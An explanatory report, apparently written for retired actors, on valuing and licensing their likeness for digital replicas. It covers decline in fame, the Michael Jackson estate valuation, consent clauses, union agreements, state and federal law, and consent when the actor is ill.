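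The two-phase pattern also appears in music. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) measured how much each week's American charts overlap with those of later weeks. The overlap vanished after about 1,000 weeks for albums and about 100 weeks for songs.

If likeness income follows the same pattern, a single *d* gives a misleading price. Suppose $70,000 of the $100,000 comes from recent fame and shrinks by 25% a year, while $30,000 comes from lasting fame and shrinks by 2%. The formula values the recent fame at $220,000 and the lasting fame at $275,000, so lasting fame provides less than a third of the first year's income but more than half of the value. An actor who retired twenty years ago, as Joey Wong had when she signed with NetEase, has probably already been through most of the fast decline. Such an actor's likeness may be worth less than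 that of a star who retired last year, but it should keep its value better.

Evidence from newspapers suggests that the most famous people stay famous longest. *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's* (Tomkins, 2012) reports a study of personal names in news articles from 1895 to 2010. The typical duration of fame stayed the same throughout that period, but for the most famous people it has risen gently since the 1940s.

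#### When a famous person dies

Public figures get a burst of attention when they die, but it soon passes. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014, from a year before each death to a year after. For the median person, mentions peaked at about 95 times their pre-death level in English-language online news and about 280 times on Twitter. They dropped steeply for around 30 days and then levelled off.

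The researchers describe the average curve as *at*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *c*, a burst of attention that fades as the days *t* pass, plus a constant level *c*. Although they fitted the curve only to data from after death, *c* was close to the level of attention before it. For at least a year, most people seem to keep the fame they already had.

People varied widely around these averages. In the news, mentions of 62% of them spiked briefly, and the deaths of another 28% went largely unnoticed. Only 7% had a large and lasting rise. The remaining 3% had been extremely famous, and mentions of them tended to decline. West and colleagues found the biggest lasting gains among artists, which is encouraging for actors' heirs. But dying young and unnaturally also helped, and that won't apply to a retired actor who dies at 90. After the actor John Hurt died in 2017, visits to his Wikipedia page followed the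 usual course. They fell sharply for seven to ten days and then settled slightly above their earlier level, according to *Temporal evolution of notoriety of Wikipedia pages with origin in social networks* (2017).

#### Retired and still alive

For living people who have retired, the closest evidence again comes from tennis. *Untangling Performance from Success* (2015) found that people keep visiting players' Wikipedia pages after the players stop competing. Actors might keep more of their audience, since people rewatch old films far more than old matches. But there seems to be no study of public attention to actors after they retire, or of their licence income, so any precise *d* for a retired actor is a guess.

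### The valuation of Michael Jackson's likeness

The most detailed public valuation of a likeness came out of a tax dispute. When Michael Jackson died in June 2009, his estate owed tax on everything he left, including the right to license his name and face. The estate put a lower value on that right than the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did. In *Estate of Michael J. Jackson v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2021), the U.S. Tax Court had to decide what an informed buyer would have paid for it on the day he died.

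| Who valued it | Value of the likeness |
|---|---|
| The estate, on its tax return | $2,105 |
| The IRS, after its audit | $434,264,000 |
| The estate, at trial | $3,078,000 |
| The IRS, at trial | $161,307,045 |
| The court | $4,153,912 |

The accountants based the first figure on what Jackson's likeness earned in his last years, which was almost nothing. Judge Holmes compared that figure to the price of a heavily used 20-year-old Honda Civic.

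For the trial, the estate hired Mark Roesler, head of CMG Worldwide, the agency that later brought dead celebrities' voices to ElevenLabs. Roesler reviewed 30 years of Jackson's deals and tried to separate payment for the likeness from payment for Jackson's own work, such as appearing in a commercial. He gave more weight to recent years and arrived at about $1.6 million a year. He then forecast revenue for the ten years after Jackson's death, and an appraiser, Jay Fishman, estimated the costs. The court adopted both sets of figures.

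| Year after death | Revenue | Costs | Income | Present value at 15.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500,000 | $1,740,000 | $760,000 | $707,474 |
| 3 | $3,000,000 | $2,040,000 | $960,000 | $671,053 |
| 5 | $2,500,000 | $1,740,000 | $760,000 | $398,922 |
| 10 | $1,250,000 | $990,000 | $260,000 | $66,683 |
| All of 1–10 | $22,250,000 | $15,750,000 | $6,500,000 | $3,843,378 |
| All of 11–70 | | | Falls 5% a year | $310,533 |

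The first ten of the seventy years account for 92.5% of the value. From the third year to the tenth, revenue falls by about 12% a year, but income after costs falls by about 17% because publicity costs stay at $240,000 a year. The *d* in the formula has to be the decline in income after costs, so a licensor who looks only at fees will overestimate how long the likeness keeps earning. The decline later slows to 5%, so the forecast falls quickly and then slowly, much like the memory researchers' curve.

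Costs were 71% of revenue over the ten years. Fishman allowed 35% of revenue for commissions, 20% for lawyers to pursue unauthorized use of the likeness, and 5% for administration. A retired actor who pays an agent 10% and has no reputation to repair should keep much more, although replicas may increase legal costs.

#### How the court treated scandal

The publicity costs were meant to repair Jackson's image. He had faced accusations of child abuse since 1993, which he denied, and a jury acquitted him in the only criminal case, in 2005. The U.S. Tax Court had to consider what a buyer in 2009 would have thought of the accusations, but it made no finding about what he had done.

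Advertisers had avoided Jackson for years before he died. He earned nothing from his likeness in 2006, 2007 or 2008, and $24 in the last six months of his life. His Q score, the share of people familiar with a celebrity who call that celebrity a favourite, began to fall by 1995. He had no score for 2007 or 2008, which the judge took as a sign that companies no longer thought it worth asking about him. His last planned concerts sold 360,000 tickets almost at once, yet the promoter couldn't get a merchandise deal signed before he died. People wanted his music but not merchandise with his face on it. A disgraced actor could likewise find that audiences still watch the films but no advertiser wants to license the actor's likeness.

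Roesler thought that death can make the public more forgiving. The court accepted that Jackson's death would bring a temporary boom but agreed that the scandal would limit it.

#### Why the IRS figure was so high

The IRS's expert, Weston Anson, imagined five projects: a themed attraction, merchandise, a Cirque du Soleil show, a film and a Broadway musical. The court rejected his analysis as "fantasy". He counted income from Jackson's songs as if it came from his likeness, included projects that nobody could have foreseen in June 2009, and left out all the costs of managing the rights. He also hurt his credibility by lying on the stand about earlier work for the IRS.

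Anson's largest item was a themed attraction, at nearly $87 million. He modelled it on a deal in which a developer guaranteed Elvis Presley's rights holders at least $169 million over ten years. The developer made only one payment, of $9 million, which was late, and the deal had collapsed by March 2009. Newspapers usually report the guaranteed amount in such contracts, which can be many times what the licensor eventually receives.

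Jackson's estate did much better than the forecast. Bravado, a merchandise company, soon paid it a $10 million advance, nearly half of what Roesler had expected from ten years of licensing. But Bravado needed five years and an unusual deal with a slot-machine company to earn back its advances. The judge was valuing the likeness as of one day, so the later success did not prove his figure wrong, though it does show how unreliable any such forecast is.

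### What buyers have paid for whole likenesses

Some owners sell the rights outright instead of licensing them, and a few of the prices are public. In 2005 the entertainment company CKX bought 85% of Elvis Presley's business in a deal worth about $100 million. That price covered much more than his likeness, including the right to run Graceland, his former home, and a share of his royalties.

Marilyn Monroe's rights are a better guide for actors. Authentic Brands Group, which owns and licenses well-known names, reportedly paid $20 million to $30 million for them in 2011, almost half a century after her death. Of the six celebrities Roesler compared with Jackson, Monroe's likeness earned the most, about $3.1 million a year, and Princess Diana's earned the least, $52,000, according to the U.S. Tax Court.

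At a 10% discount rate, the formula implies that the buyer expected the $3.1 million income to fall by 7% a year if the price was $20 million, or by 1% a year if it was $30 million. But the $3.1 million is revenue, and if costs took half of it, the buyer must have expected the income to grow by roughly 2% to 4% a year to justify the price. Authentic Brands presumably thought it could license Monroe more aggressively than the previous owner had.

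Muhammad Ali's 2006 deal with CKX is probably the nearest thing to a market price for the whole likeness of a living, retired person. CKX paid $50 million for 80% of the rights in his name and image, which valued the whole at $62.5 million. Ali had retired from boxing 25 years earlier and had Parkinson's disease. At a 10% discount rate, and with income falling 3% a year, that valuation required about $7.4 million of income after costs in the first year. Headlines wrongly reported that Bruce Willis had made this kind of sale. Very few actors are as famous as Ali, so his price is a poor guide to what a former television detective could get.

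### Why lists of top-earning dead celebrities mislead

Every autumn *Forbes* estimates which dead celebrities earned the most. The 2026 list has 13 names, and Forbes Israel's *כוכבים לנצח* (2026) explains where much of the money came from.

| Name | Estimated earnings | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Quincy Jones | $150 million | Sale of most of his music rights and other assets |
| Michael Jackson | $140 million | Music, stage shows and licensing, lifted by a film about his life |
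| Dr. Seuss | $80 million | Books and characters |
| Elvis Presley | $75 million | Graceland, merchandise and music |
| Dolly Parton | $46 million | Music, and half of the Dollywood theme park |

None of these five was famous mainly for acting, and neither were the next two, Bob Marley and Prince. An actor, Elizabeth Taylor, did top the list in 2012, but mostly because an auction house had sold her jewellery, clothes and art.

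Very little of this money is payment for a likeness. Jones came first because he sold a music catalogue, a one-time sale that won't appear in next year's figures. MaGee's *Michael Jackson Earned $140 Million After His Death* (2026) also reports that Jackson came second, in the year when a film about him took more than $1 billion. By 2021, *Forbes* had put his earnings since his death at $2.1 billion, and Mayer Brown's *What Are You Worth?* (2021) compares that with the $4 million the court allowed for his likeness. Much of the difference comes from copyrights. The estate's best year, 2016, brought in $825 million, of which $750 million was presumably Sony's payment for his half of a music publisher.

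An outside company bought most of Marley's music rights in 2018, while his family kept his name and image and licenses them for a range of products. An actor can't learn what the name and image earn on their own from a list that gives one total for Marley, $25 million.

The other problem is survivorship bias, because a list of top earners contains only the likenesses that lasted. Imagine 100 likenesses that each earn $100,000 in the first year. Income falls by 3% a year for ten of them and by 25% a year for the other ninety. After twenty years, each of the ten still earns about $54,000 and each of the ninety about $300. Anyone who studies only the top earners will conclude that a likeness's income falls by 3% a year, but the total income of all 100 has fallen by about 13% a year. An actor who signs today doesn't know whether their likeness will be among the ten or the ninety.

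#### Actors and musicians

A successful musician often owns songs or recordings and earns money whenever people listen to them. A retired actor rarely owns the films they appeared in and gets residuals at most. Ownership also affects licensing. An advertiser that wants Jackson's face with "Thriller" can get much of what it needs from his estate. An advertiser that wants a retired star in a famous role also needs permission from the studio, which may refuse or charge most of the budget.

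Actors have an advantage because their faces are a bigger part of what audiences remember about them. This may be why an actress earned more from her likeness than Presley did in Roesler's comparison. Studios also keep an actor's face in public view at their own expense whenever they put an old film on a streaming service, although the actor can't stop them from taking it off.

### What could speed up or slow the decline

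Actual income from a likeness does not fall steadily. The court forecast that Jackson's likeness would earn less each year from about 2012, but Forbes Israel reports that the 2026 film raised income from licensing his name and image, 17 years after he died. A studio can do the same for an actor by continuing a series, as Lucasfilm did for James Earl Jones's voice.

If a likeness earns $100,000 a year and its earnings fall by 10% annually, it would earn about $59,000 after five years. If a hit then restored earnings to $100,000 and the decline began again, the likeness would be worth about $140,000 more on the day of signing. A one-in-ten chance of such a hit is therefore worth about $14,000 at signing, and under a perpetual buyout the whole gain would go to the buyer. Some revivals fail. A Marley show in Las Vegas closed six months after it opened, and a film about Bruce Springsteen flopped.

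An actor can license different ages separately to reach different audiences, perhaps their thirties to a game company now and their sixties to an insurer later. But the people who remember an actor's younger face are getting older. Someone who saw *A Chinese Ghost Story* at 20 when it came out in 1987 is now 59. Unless the game introduces Wong to younger players, the audience for her younger face will shrink however good the replica looks.

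Cheaper replicas could raise or lower an actor's income from a likeness. In the bargaining model, a lower production cost raises the most a buyer will pay for the likeness and brings in small buyers who could not afford a replica before. But the same technology also makes synthetic performers cheaper and better, which gives buyers a better alternative to licensing a real actor, and it makes copying a face without paying easier. Famous actors seem more likely to gain than obscure ones.

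A scandal can end the income altogether. A 2% chance of this each year raises the rate of decline in the formula from 10% to 11.8% and lowers the value from $550,000 to about $505,000. Retirement reduces the risk of new misconduct on set or in interviews, but old conduct can still come to light, and a badly chosen licence can itself cause a scandal.

Overuse is the one cause of decline that an actor largely controls. Suppose the actor accepts every offer, and the yearly decline in income rises from 10% to 25% as the public tires of the face. First-year income would have to rise from $100,000 to $175,000 to make up for the faster decline. An 85-year-old actor who cares only about the next ten years would need $155,000. The actor's children, who may inherit what is left, would prefer that the actor accept fewer offers.

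## What must an actor's consent say?

An actor can limit how a company uses a replica mainly through the consent clause, the part of the contract that gives permission. A good clause names one project, describes what the replica will do in it, and requires the producer to ask again for anything else. American union contracts require a "reasonably specific description" of each use, and courts in California and New York may not enforce some clauses that lack one. But lawmakers and unions wrote these rules mostly with working actors in mind. A retired actor may sign a licence that involves no work, or may have signed the relevant contract decades before anyone could make a replica.

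### A weak clause and a better one

Many old entertainment contracts contain wording along these lines:

> The Company may use and simulate the Performer's name, voice and likeness for any purpose, in all media now known or later devised, throughout the universe, in perpetuity.

A company could read that as permission for a sequel, a gambling advertisement or a chatbot. Suppose that a retired actor who once played a police inspector agrees to let a replica play him again in one new film. A better clause might read:

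> The Company may make a digital replica of the Performer's face and voice, as they appear in the films listed in Schedule A, and use it to portray Inspector Hale in the feature film *Harbour Lights*. The replica may appear only in the three scenes in Schedule B, for no more than eight minutes in total, and may speak only the dialogue in those scenes, in English and French. The Company may create replica performances until 31 December 2027. It may show the finished film worldwide, in cinemas, on television and by streaming, for as long as the film is in copyright. It may not use the replica, the Performer's recordings or anything made from them to train any AI system except the one that produces these scenes. Every other use needs the Performer's written permission, which the Performer may refuse for any reason.

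An actor's consent must list the scenes that will use the likeness as well as name the project, because a producer can rewrite a film after the actor signs and turn a cameo into a leading role.

A stated purpose can also help an actor in court. Paul Lehrman, an American voice actor, recorded scripts for an anonymous online customer who told him they were for academic research. He and another actor, Linnea Sage, later sued the company Lovo, alleging that it had turned their recordings into synthetic voices for sale. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed several of their claims but let them pursue others for breach of contract and violation of the state's likeness law. If Lehrman had agreed to the weak clause above, he would have had no broken promise to sue over.

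The **medium** and **territory** matter less for a film than for an advertisement. Streaming services release films in dozens of countries at once, so a producer can hardly accept a licence for France alone. But an insurer that sells policies only in Japan doesn't need worldwide rights, and the actor can license the other countries to someone else. The film clause should still exclude games, theme parks and live shows, which would need new performances from the replica.

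The better clause on **duration** sets separate limits for generating new scenes with the replica and for showing the finished film. The producer needs to show the film for decades but doesn't need to generate new scenes once it is complete. If one term covers both, a five-year limit would make the film unusable after five years, while an unlimited term would let the producer generate new performances forever.

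The clause fixes the **age depicted** by listing films. A phrase like "in his thirties" would be harder to apply, because make-up and lighting can change how old an actor looks, and few viewers could say whether a replica is 38 or 42. The list also stops the producer from showing the actor as he is now, which may matter a great deal to an actor who is ill.

An actor may want to license their voice without their face, as Michael Caine did. If the actor licenses both, the contract should say whether the producer may use one without the other. Otherwise the producer could give the actor's voice to a cartoon character or dub the actor's face with someone else's voice.

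**Languages** need their own line in the consent because a voice model can speak languages the actor never learned. An actor who doesn't know Korean can't check a Korean translation by listening to it, so he may prefer to allow only languages that he or someone he trusts understands. Dubbing with a replica also takes work from actors who would otherwise have dubbed the part.

The consent's ban on AI training has to include an exception for the model that produces the replica, since the company can't make a replica without training one. The ban should also cover the replica's output, because developers can train other models on it.

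If an actor doesn't answer a request to approve a further use, the contract should count that as refusal. Some contracts instead treat silence as approval after a week or two, which is risky for an 88-year-old who may be in hospital.

### What American union contracts require

SAG-AFTRA's film and television agreement has required much of this since 2023. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and the consent must be "clear and conspicuous", meaning an ordinary reader would notice and understand it. Bold type in the middle of a long contract is not enough. The performer must also sign or initial the consent separately.

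The agreement does not define "reasonably specific". SAG-AFTRA is confident that an arbitrator would interpret it as requiring real detail. "Use in connection with the picture" would probably fail, while "the replica plays Hale in two hospital scenes" should pass. Many descriptions could fall between these examples, and an actor who thinks a description is too vague can ask the union to review it before signing.

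The producer needs new consent for each new film and for any use of the replica that differs from what the performer agreed to, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members. The producer can get consent for several episodes of a series at once, but only if it identifies each episode and describes what the replica will do in it.

The producer must also give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. SAG-AFTRA (2024) negotiated the same notice period for network television, which covers programmes such as talk shows and soap operas. For commercials, the notice is due before an advertiser creates or uses a replica, according to DLA Piper.

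The film rule does little for a retired actor whose replica is made entirely from archive film, because nobody needs to scan him. He still has to consent to the use, but he may get the description and the contract on the same day. Even two days would be short notice if he wants a lawyer and a relative to read the contract first. He has no shooting date to meet, so he can reasonably ask for a month.

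SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned, which can make a working actor's consent a formality. A retired actor has a more genuine choice, because if he refuses he loses the fee but not a job he was counting on.

#### The 2026 changes

The agreement that took effect in July 2026 closed several gaps in the consent rules. The Association of Talent Agents summarises the main ones.

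A replica made from a film's own footage now counts as employment-based, so a producer can't avoid the consent rules by not scanning the actor. A producer that wants a scan must have a business reason it can state, though it doesn't have to volunteer that reason to the actor.

Under the 2023 terms, a producer could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. Producers will need consent for films that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 falls under the old rule even if the studio dubs it in 2028, so an actor who signs before July 2027 should still list the permitted languages.

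The negotiators also narrowed an exception for digital alterations. A producer may alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day of filming the scene. So if a retired actor returns for one day's work, the producer can't add a confession to the script afterwards and have his replica deliver it without his consent.

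Producers could previously keep using a replica during a strike to the extent that the actor had agreed beforehand. Now they may not use one during a strike if consent is required and the performer could refuse to work. A producer might argue that a retired actor doesn't meet the second condition, because someone who does no work on the film has no work to refuse. A retired member who doesn't want his face to help break a strike should add a sentence to his consent forbidding any use of the replica during one.

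### California and New York

Two states have gone further and made some consent clauses unenforceable. California's AB 2602, now section 927 of the state's Labor Code, applies to replica performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025. A clause in a contract for personal or professional services fails if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
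2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the act requires.

For the third condition, the lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights, and the person must have signed or initialled clearly stated commercial terms. A union can take the lawyer's place if its collective agreement expressly deals with replicas, but an agent or manager who isn't a lawyer cannot.

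Because a clause must meet all three conditions to fail, a vague clause can survive if the actor had a lawyer.

| Consent clause | Who represented the actor | Effect of AB 2602 |
|---|---|---|
| "Any use in any medium" | Nobody, or only an agent | Unenforceable for new replica performances |
| "Any use in any medium" | A lawyer who negotiated the replica rights | The clause stands if the actor signed clear commercial terms |
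| "Any use in any medium" | A union whose agreement covers replicas | The clause stands under the act, but the union's own rules still apply |
| Three named scenes | Nobody | The clause stands |

The second row means that hiring a lawyer can remove the act's protection. The legislature presumably assumed that a competent lawyer would not let a client sign a contract allowing "any use in any medium". A retired actor who asks a family solicitor to glance over the contract may lose the protection, because the producer can cite the solicitor's involvement, and still get poor advice, because the solicitor may never have seen a replica clause.

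There is also an exception for uses that match the contract's terms and the "fundamental character" of what the actor recorded. It lets a producer fix a line of dialogue without having described the repair in advance. If a clause fails, the rest of the contract remains in force, but the producer lacks permission for the replica.

New York's law, which took effect on the same day, uses nearly the same three conditions. Neither state bans replicas or sets a maximum term, so an actor can agree to a very long licence if it is specific enough.

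Both laws fit a retired actor's new licence badly. Someone who licenses old recordings and does nothing else may not have a contract for services. A producer could also argue that the replica isn't replacing work that a retired person "would otherwise have performed in person". The actor could answer that, if replicas didn't exist, any producer who wanted Inspector Hale would have had to hire him. The actor's reading seems better, because otherwise the people least able to perform would have the least protection. But a more specific clause would settle the matter, so an actor shouldn't rely on that reading.

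### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give everyone in the country a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Senators first introduced it in 2024 and reintroduced it in 2025. The current version is S. 4591 (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026).

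The NO FAKES Act had not become law by late November. On 21 November, the head of Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, was still pressing Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

Under the 2025 version, a living person could license the right but not sell it outright. An adult's licence could last no more than ten years, and it had to be in writing, be signed and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Licences under a union agreement that deals with replicas were exempt. The 2026 bill, S. 4591, may have changed these terms, so anyone drafting a licence with the bill in mind should check its text before treating ten years as the limit.

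Such a cap would rule out the perpetual grant in the weak clause, which California and New York law don't directly prohibit. A company could still ask for ten years, then another ten. The cap also wouldn't guarantee that the actor makes the decision. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who specialises in the right of publicity, has criticised the bill for letting an "authorized representative" license the right without the individual's direct consent. That representative could be an attorney or guardian acting for an actor with dementia, but could also be a manager with a broadly worded contract from 1995.

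The free-speech objections concern other parts of the bill. Online platforms would have to remove an unauthorised replica after a complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that platforms would take down lawful satire and commentary to avoid liability, so anyone could get a video they dislike removed by complaining. The Motion Picture Association warned in 2024 that heirs might block films about real people, but it supported the bill after senators revised it. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised First Amendment concerns in committee, which they expected to resolve before the full Senate voted.

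The objection about takedowns is serious, since platforms have little reason to defend a stranger's parody. But Congress could rewrite the complaints procedure without changing the licence limits. Those limits affect only companies that have agreed to pay for a likeness, so they don't restrict anyone who wants to mock or criticise an actor.

### Britain and Germany

The union Equity negotiated a three-year offer with Pact, the trade body for British film and television producers, on terms much like SAG-AFTRA's. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer and that Equity recommended accepting it. The ballot closed on 30 November. If members accepted the offer, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

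Under the offer, producers can no longer get "blanket consent" to a replica, only permission for a specific project, according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). They also may not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". As reported, that wording doesn't include the American condition that the performer could have refused to work, so it may suit a retired actor better.

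EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), which draws partly on The Guardian, adds that producers would pay for using a replica and restrict access to it. Equity also wanted producers to get informed consent before using performances to train AI systems, but it told members that the offer doesn't explicitly require this. The American film agreement doesn't require the performer's consent for such training either, so in both countries an actor who objects to AI training has to write the ban into his own contract.

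Equity's members had some leverage because producers need them on set. In an advisory ballot in December 2025, with a turnout of 75.1%, 99.6% of voters said they would refuse digital scanning to win AI protections. Retired actors can't apply that pressure. Equity's public summary doesn't set out the detailed replica terms, so it is also uncertain how far the offer would protect someone whose replica appears in a production that never employed them.

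Equity had already reached a smaller agreement for programmes that the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C commissions. It bars producers from digitally recreating or reusing a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent, and it lasts until the end of 2027, according to the Morning Star. Members approved it unanimously.

In Germany, producers and the actors' unions agreed an AI annex to their collective agreement in 2024. It also starts from the principle that a producer needs the performer's consent for a digital replica. German actors depend somewhat less on such an annex than British ones because the general law already helps them. A 1907 statute requires a person's consent before anyone publishes their portrait. When a copyright licence does not list the permitted uses, German courts limit it to what the contract's purpose requires, and they take a similar approach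 to consent for portraits. A German judge would therefore be likely to read "all media" in a 1980s film contract as covering that film and little else, whereas an American judge would probably start with the contract's wording.

### Do old "all media" contracts cover replicas?

American courts have often had to decide whether an old licence covers a later technology, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), a songwriter's licence allowed a studio to show a film with his song "by means of television". A federal appeals court held that this did not include home videocassettes. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), Stravinsky's 1939 licence allowed Disney to record *The Rite of Spring* "in any manner, medium or form" for use in *Fantasia*, and another appeals court held that this covered video.

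A studio with an "all media" clause would rely on the Disney case. But both disputes were about new ways to deliver a film that already existed. A replica gives a new performance, and permission to show an old one in every medium doesn't obviously include that. The exact words matter, and actors should look for phrases like these:

| Old wording | What it most plausibly allows | Does it cover a new replica performance? |
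|---|---|---|
| "Exhibit the picture in all media" | The finished film on video, streaming and whatever comes next | Probably not |
| "Use the likeness to advertise the picture" | Posters and trailers | At most in promotion for that film |
| "Use the likeness in merchandise based on the character" | Toys and clothing, perhaps games | Possibly in a game |
| "Simulate the voice and likeness" | Imitation, arguably by any method | The studio's best argument |

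SAG-AFTRA regards the last kind of clause as void because, in its view, employers must bargain with the union over replicas and can't acquire the right through a clause in one performer's contract. But the union admits in its FAQs that it has no arbitration decision on the point. It also says that its 2023 rules apply to any future use of a replica, regardless of the terms of the earlier contract. That should help with producers who have signed the union's agreement, but someone who buys a film library and has signed nothing may disagree.

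AB 2602 may help more with old contracts than with new ones. A 1985 film contract was plainly a contract for services, and the act covers any replica performance recorded since January 2025, however old the contract is. The union exception complicates this, because the actor's union had no rules on digital replicas in 1985 but has them now. A studio might argue that the exception depends on the current union agreement. If so, the old clause would survive the state law, and the actor would have to rely on SAG-AFTRA's own consent rules. An actor who never had a union or a lawyer, such as someone who recorded corporate voiceovers, has a simpler case.

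Old contracts can also cause trouble by giving rights to someone unexpected. The clearest example is Greg Marston's 2005 voice contract. Another is Peter Cushing's 1993 agreement about re-creating his likeness with special effects, which companies were still fighting over in court three decades later.

A retired actor should therefore collect old contracts before selling a new licence. Buyers usually ask the actor to warrant, or formally promise, that nobody else holds the same rights. If a forgotten merchandising clause gave those rights to someone else, the actor could owe the buyer damages larger than the fee. Few people have kept every contract from a forty-year career, and the studio that bought the original producer may not have copies either. A fair solution is to limit the promise to what the actor knows, list the contracts the actor can't find, and let the buyer decide whether to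 accept the risk.

### Consent and illness

A consent form is of little use if the person who signed it could not understand it. In California, as in most places, the law presumes that an adult can make decisions, and a diagnosis alone does not prove otherwise. The person must be able to communicate the decision "verbally, or by any other means", and to understand the rights and duties it creates, its probable consequences, and its significant risks, benefits and alternatives.

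England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 is similar. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person may be able to choose a film role but unable to manage a share portfolio.

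Aphasia raises different difficulties from dementia. Some people with aphasia understand far more than they can say. They may be able to consent if someone explains the contract in short sentences, shows them the scenes and gives them a reliable way to answer, such as pointing at cards. A speech therapist can check that their answers are reliable by asking the same question in two forms and comparing the responses. Others have trouble understanding speech or writing, so their yes-or-no answers can be misleading.

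An actor with early dementia may express a choice fluently but not remember the offer long enough to compare it with another. He may well understand that a computer will make him play Hale for eight minutes in one film. But hardly anyone can picture everything that "all media in perpetuity" might lead to, and an actor with memory problems is even less able to weigh it. A narrow clause is therefore also safer for the producer.

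In many American states, a person who lacked mental capacity when signing a contract, or someone acting for them, can cancel it later. English law generally protects the other side if it neither knew nor should have known about the lack of capacity. A company that licenses the face of an actor whose family has announced a dementia diagnosis could hardly claim it didn't know. Such a company would be wise to pay for an independent capacity assessment on the day of signing, and for a lawyer who acts only for the actor. A recording of the actor explaining the deal in their own words would also be good evidence that they understood it.

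The closest public dispute is over a documentary rather than a replica. In February 2024, the court-appointed guardian of Wendy Williams, a former American talk-show host, sued over a television series about her. The guardian argued that Williams, who had been diagnosed with dementia and aphasia, had been unable to consent to the filming. An appeals judge allowed the broadcast on free-speech grounds. Williams has since said publicly that she is not incapacitated. The case suggests that it can be hard to stop a release at the last minute, even when there is serious doubt about whether the consent was valid.

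#### When someone else signs

A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person, the attorney, to act for another. An ordinary one ends when the person who granted it loses capacity, which is just when a retired actor may need it. A durable power in the United States, or a lasting power in England, remains in force. If an actor loses capacity without having made either, a relative may have to ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator.

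A general power of attorney over "property and finances" does not always clearly cover use of the actor's face. In American states that treat publicity rights as property, the person holding the power has a good argument that it does. England has no such property right, and lending someone's face to a product is partly a personal decision. The safest course is to name digital replicas in the document.

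Attorneys generally have to follow what they know of the person's wishes and otherwise act in the person's interests. But the attorney is often a spouse or child who will inherit the money, and the actor may never have discussed replicas with them. A lucrative offer then arrives, and a relative must guess whether he would have liked it. Written instructions from when the actor was well would make that much easier:

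> My attorney may license my voice for audiobooks and my face and voice for the role of Inspector Hale. My attorney may not license either for advertising, and may not grant any right to create new performances for more than three years. If my attorney or a member of my attorney's family would receive any of the money, an independent lawyer must approve the licence first.

A licence that the actor signed while well normally stays in force if he later loses mental capacity, but he may then be unable to answer requests for further uses. The contract should name someone to answer for him. If nobody can, it should allow the company to finish the use he already approved but not to start a new one.

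### Long grants or short terms?

Producers have sensible reasons to want long licences. In the insurance example earlier, the replica added $400,000 in production costs. If most of that went on building the replica, a five-year licence would spread the cost to about $80,000 a year, whereas a one-year campaign would have to cover nearly all of it. A studio planning a series also doesn't want to make the first film and then find that the actor has tripled his price for the second.

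Some actors also have good reasons to prefer a long licence. A 90-year-old may prefer one larger payment now to renewal fees he might not live to collect. Someone who expects to lose mental capacity may want a long licence because a ten-year licence he chose himself could reflect his wishes better than three shorter ones negotiated by his children.

The case against perpetual grants is stronger, though. As the earlier valuation showed, the years after the tenth add little to the price unless a likeness keeps its value unusually well. By granting those years, the actor also gives up any say over uses that may not have been invented yet.

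California has long given performers some protection from very long commitments. In 1944, Olivia de Havilland won a case against Warner Bros. that confirmed the state's seven-year limit on enforcing personal service contracts. The limit probably doesn't apply to a replica licence under which the actor does no work. But a replica can perform for a company much longer than de Havilland could have, so the reason for a limit seems at least as strong.

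Most of the disagreement disappears if the contract separates finished work from new performances. A producer can have permanent rights to show *Harbour Lights* without the right to use Hale's likeness in new performances after 2027. Rights to new performances usually need to last only two or three years for a film and one year for an advertisement. A company that needs more certainty can pay for a right of first negotiation, which requires the actor to negotiate with it before offering the same role or product category to anyone else.

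Companies often ask for a renewal option, which lets them extend the licence at a fixed price without the actor's further consent. For example, an option for two more years at the same fee lets a company turn a three-year licence into a five-year one if it finds the price cheap. If the actor grants an option at all, he should charge for it separately and make it end when he dies or loses capacity, unless he has already decided in writing that it should continue.

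## How can an actor limit harm to their reputation?

Approval rights work well for films and commercials because the actor can veto a script, a shot or a finished advertisement before the public sees it. A game character or assistant that talks live generates its sentences while the customer is listening, so nobody can approve them first. It needs tight limits on the subjects it can discuss and a way for someone to turn it off quickly.

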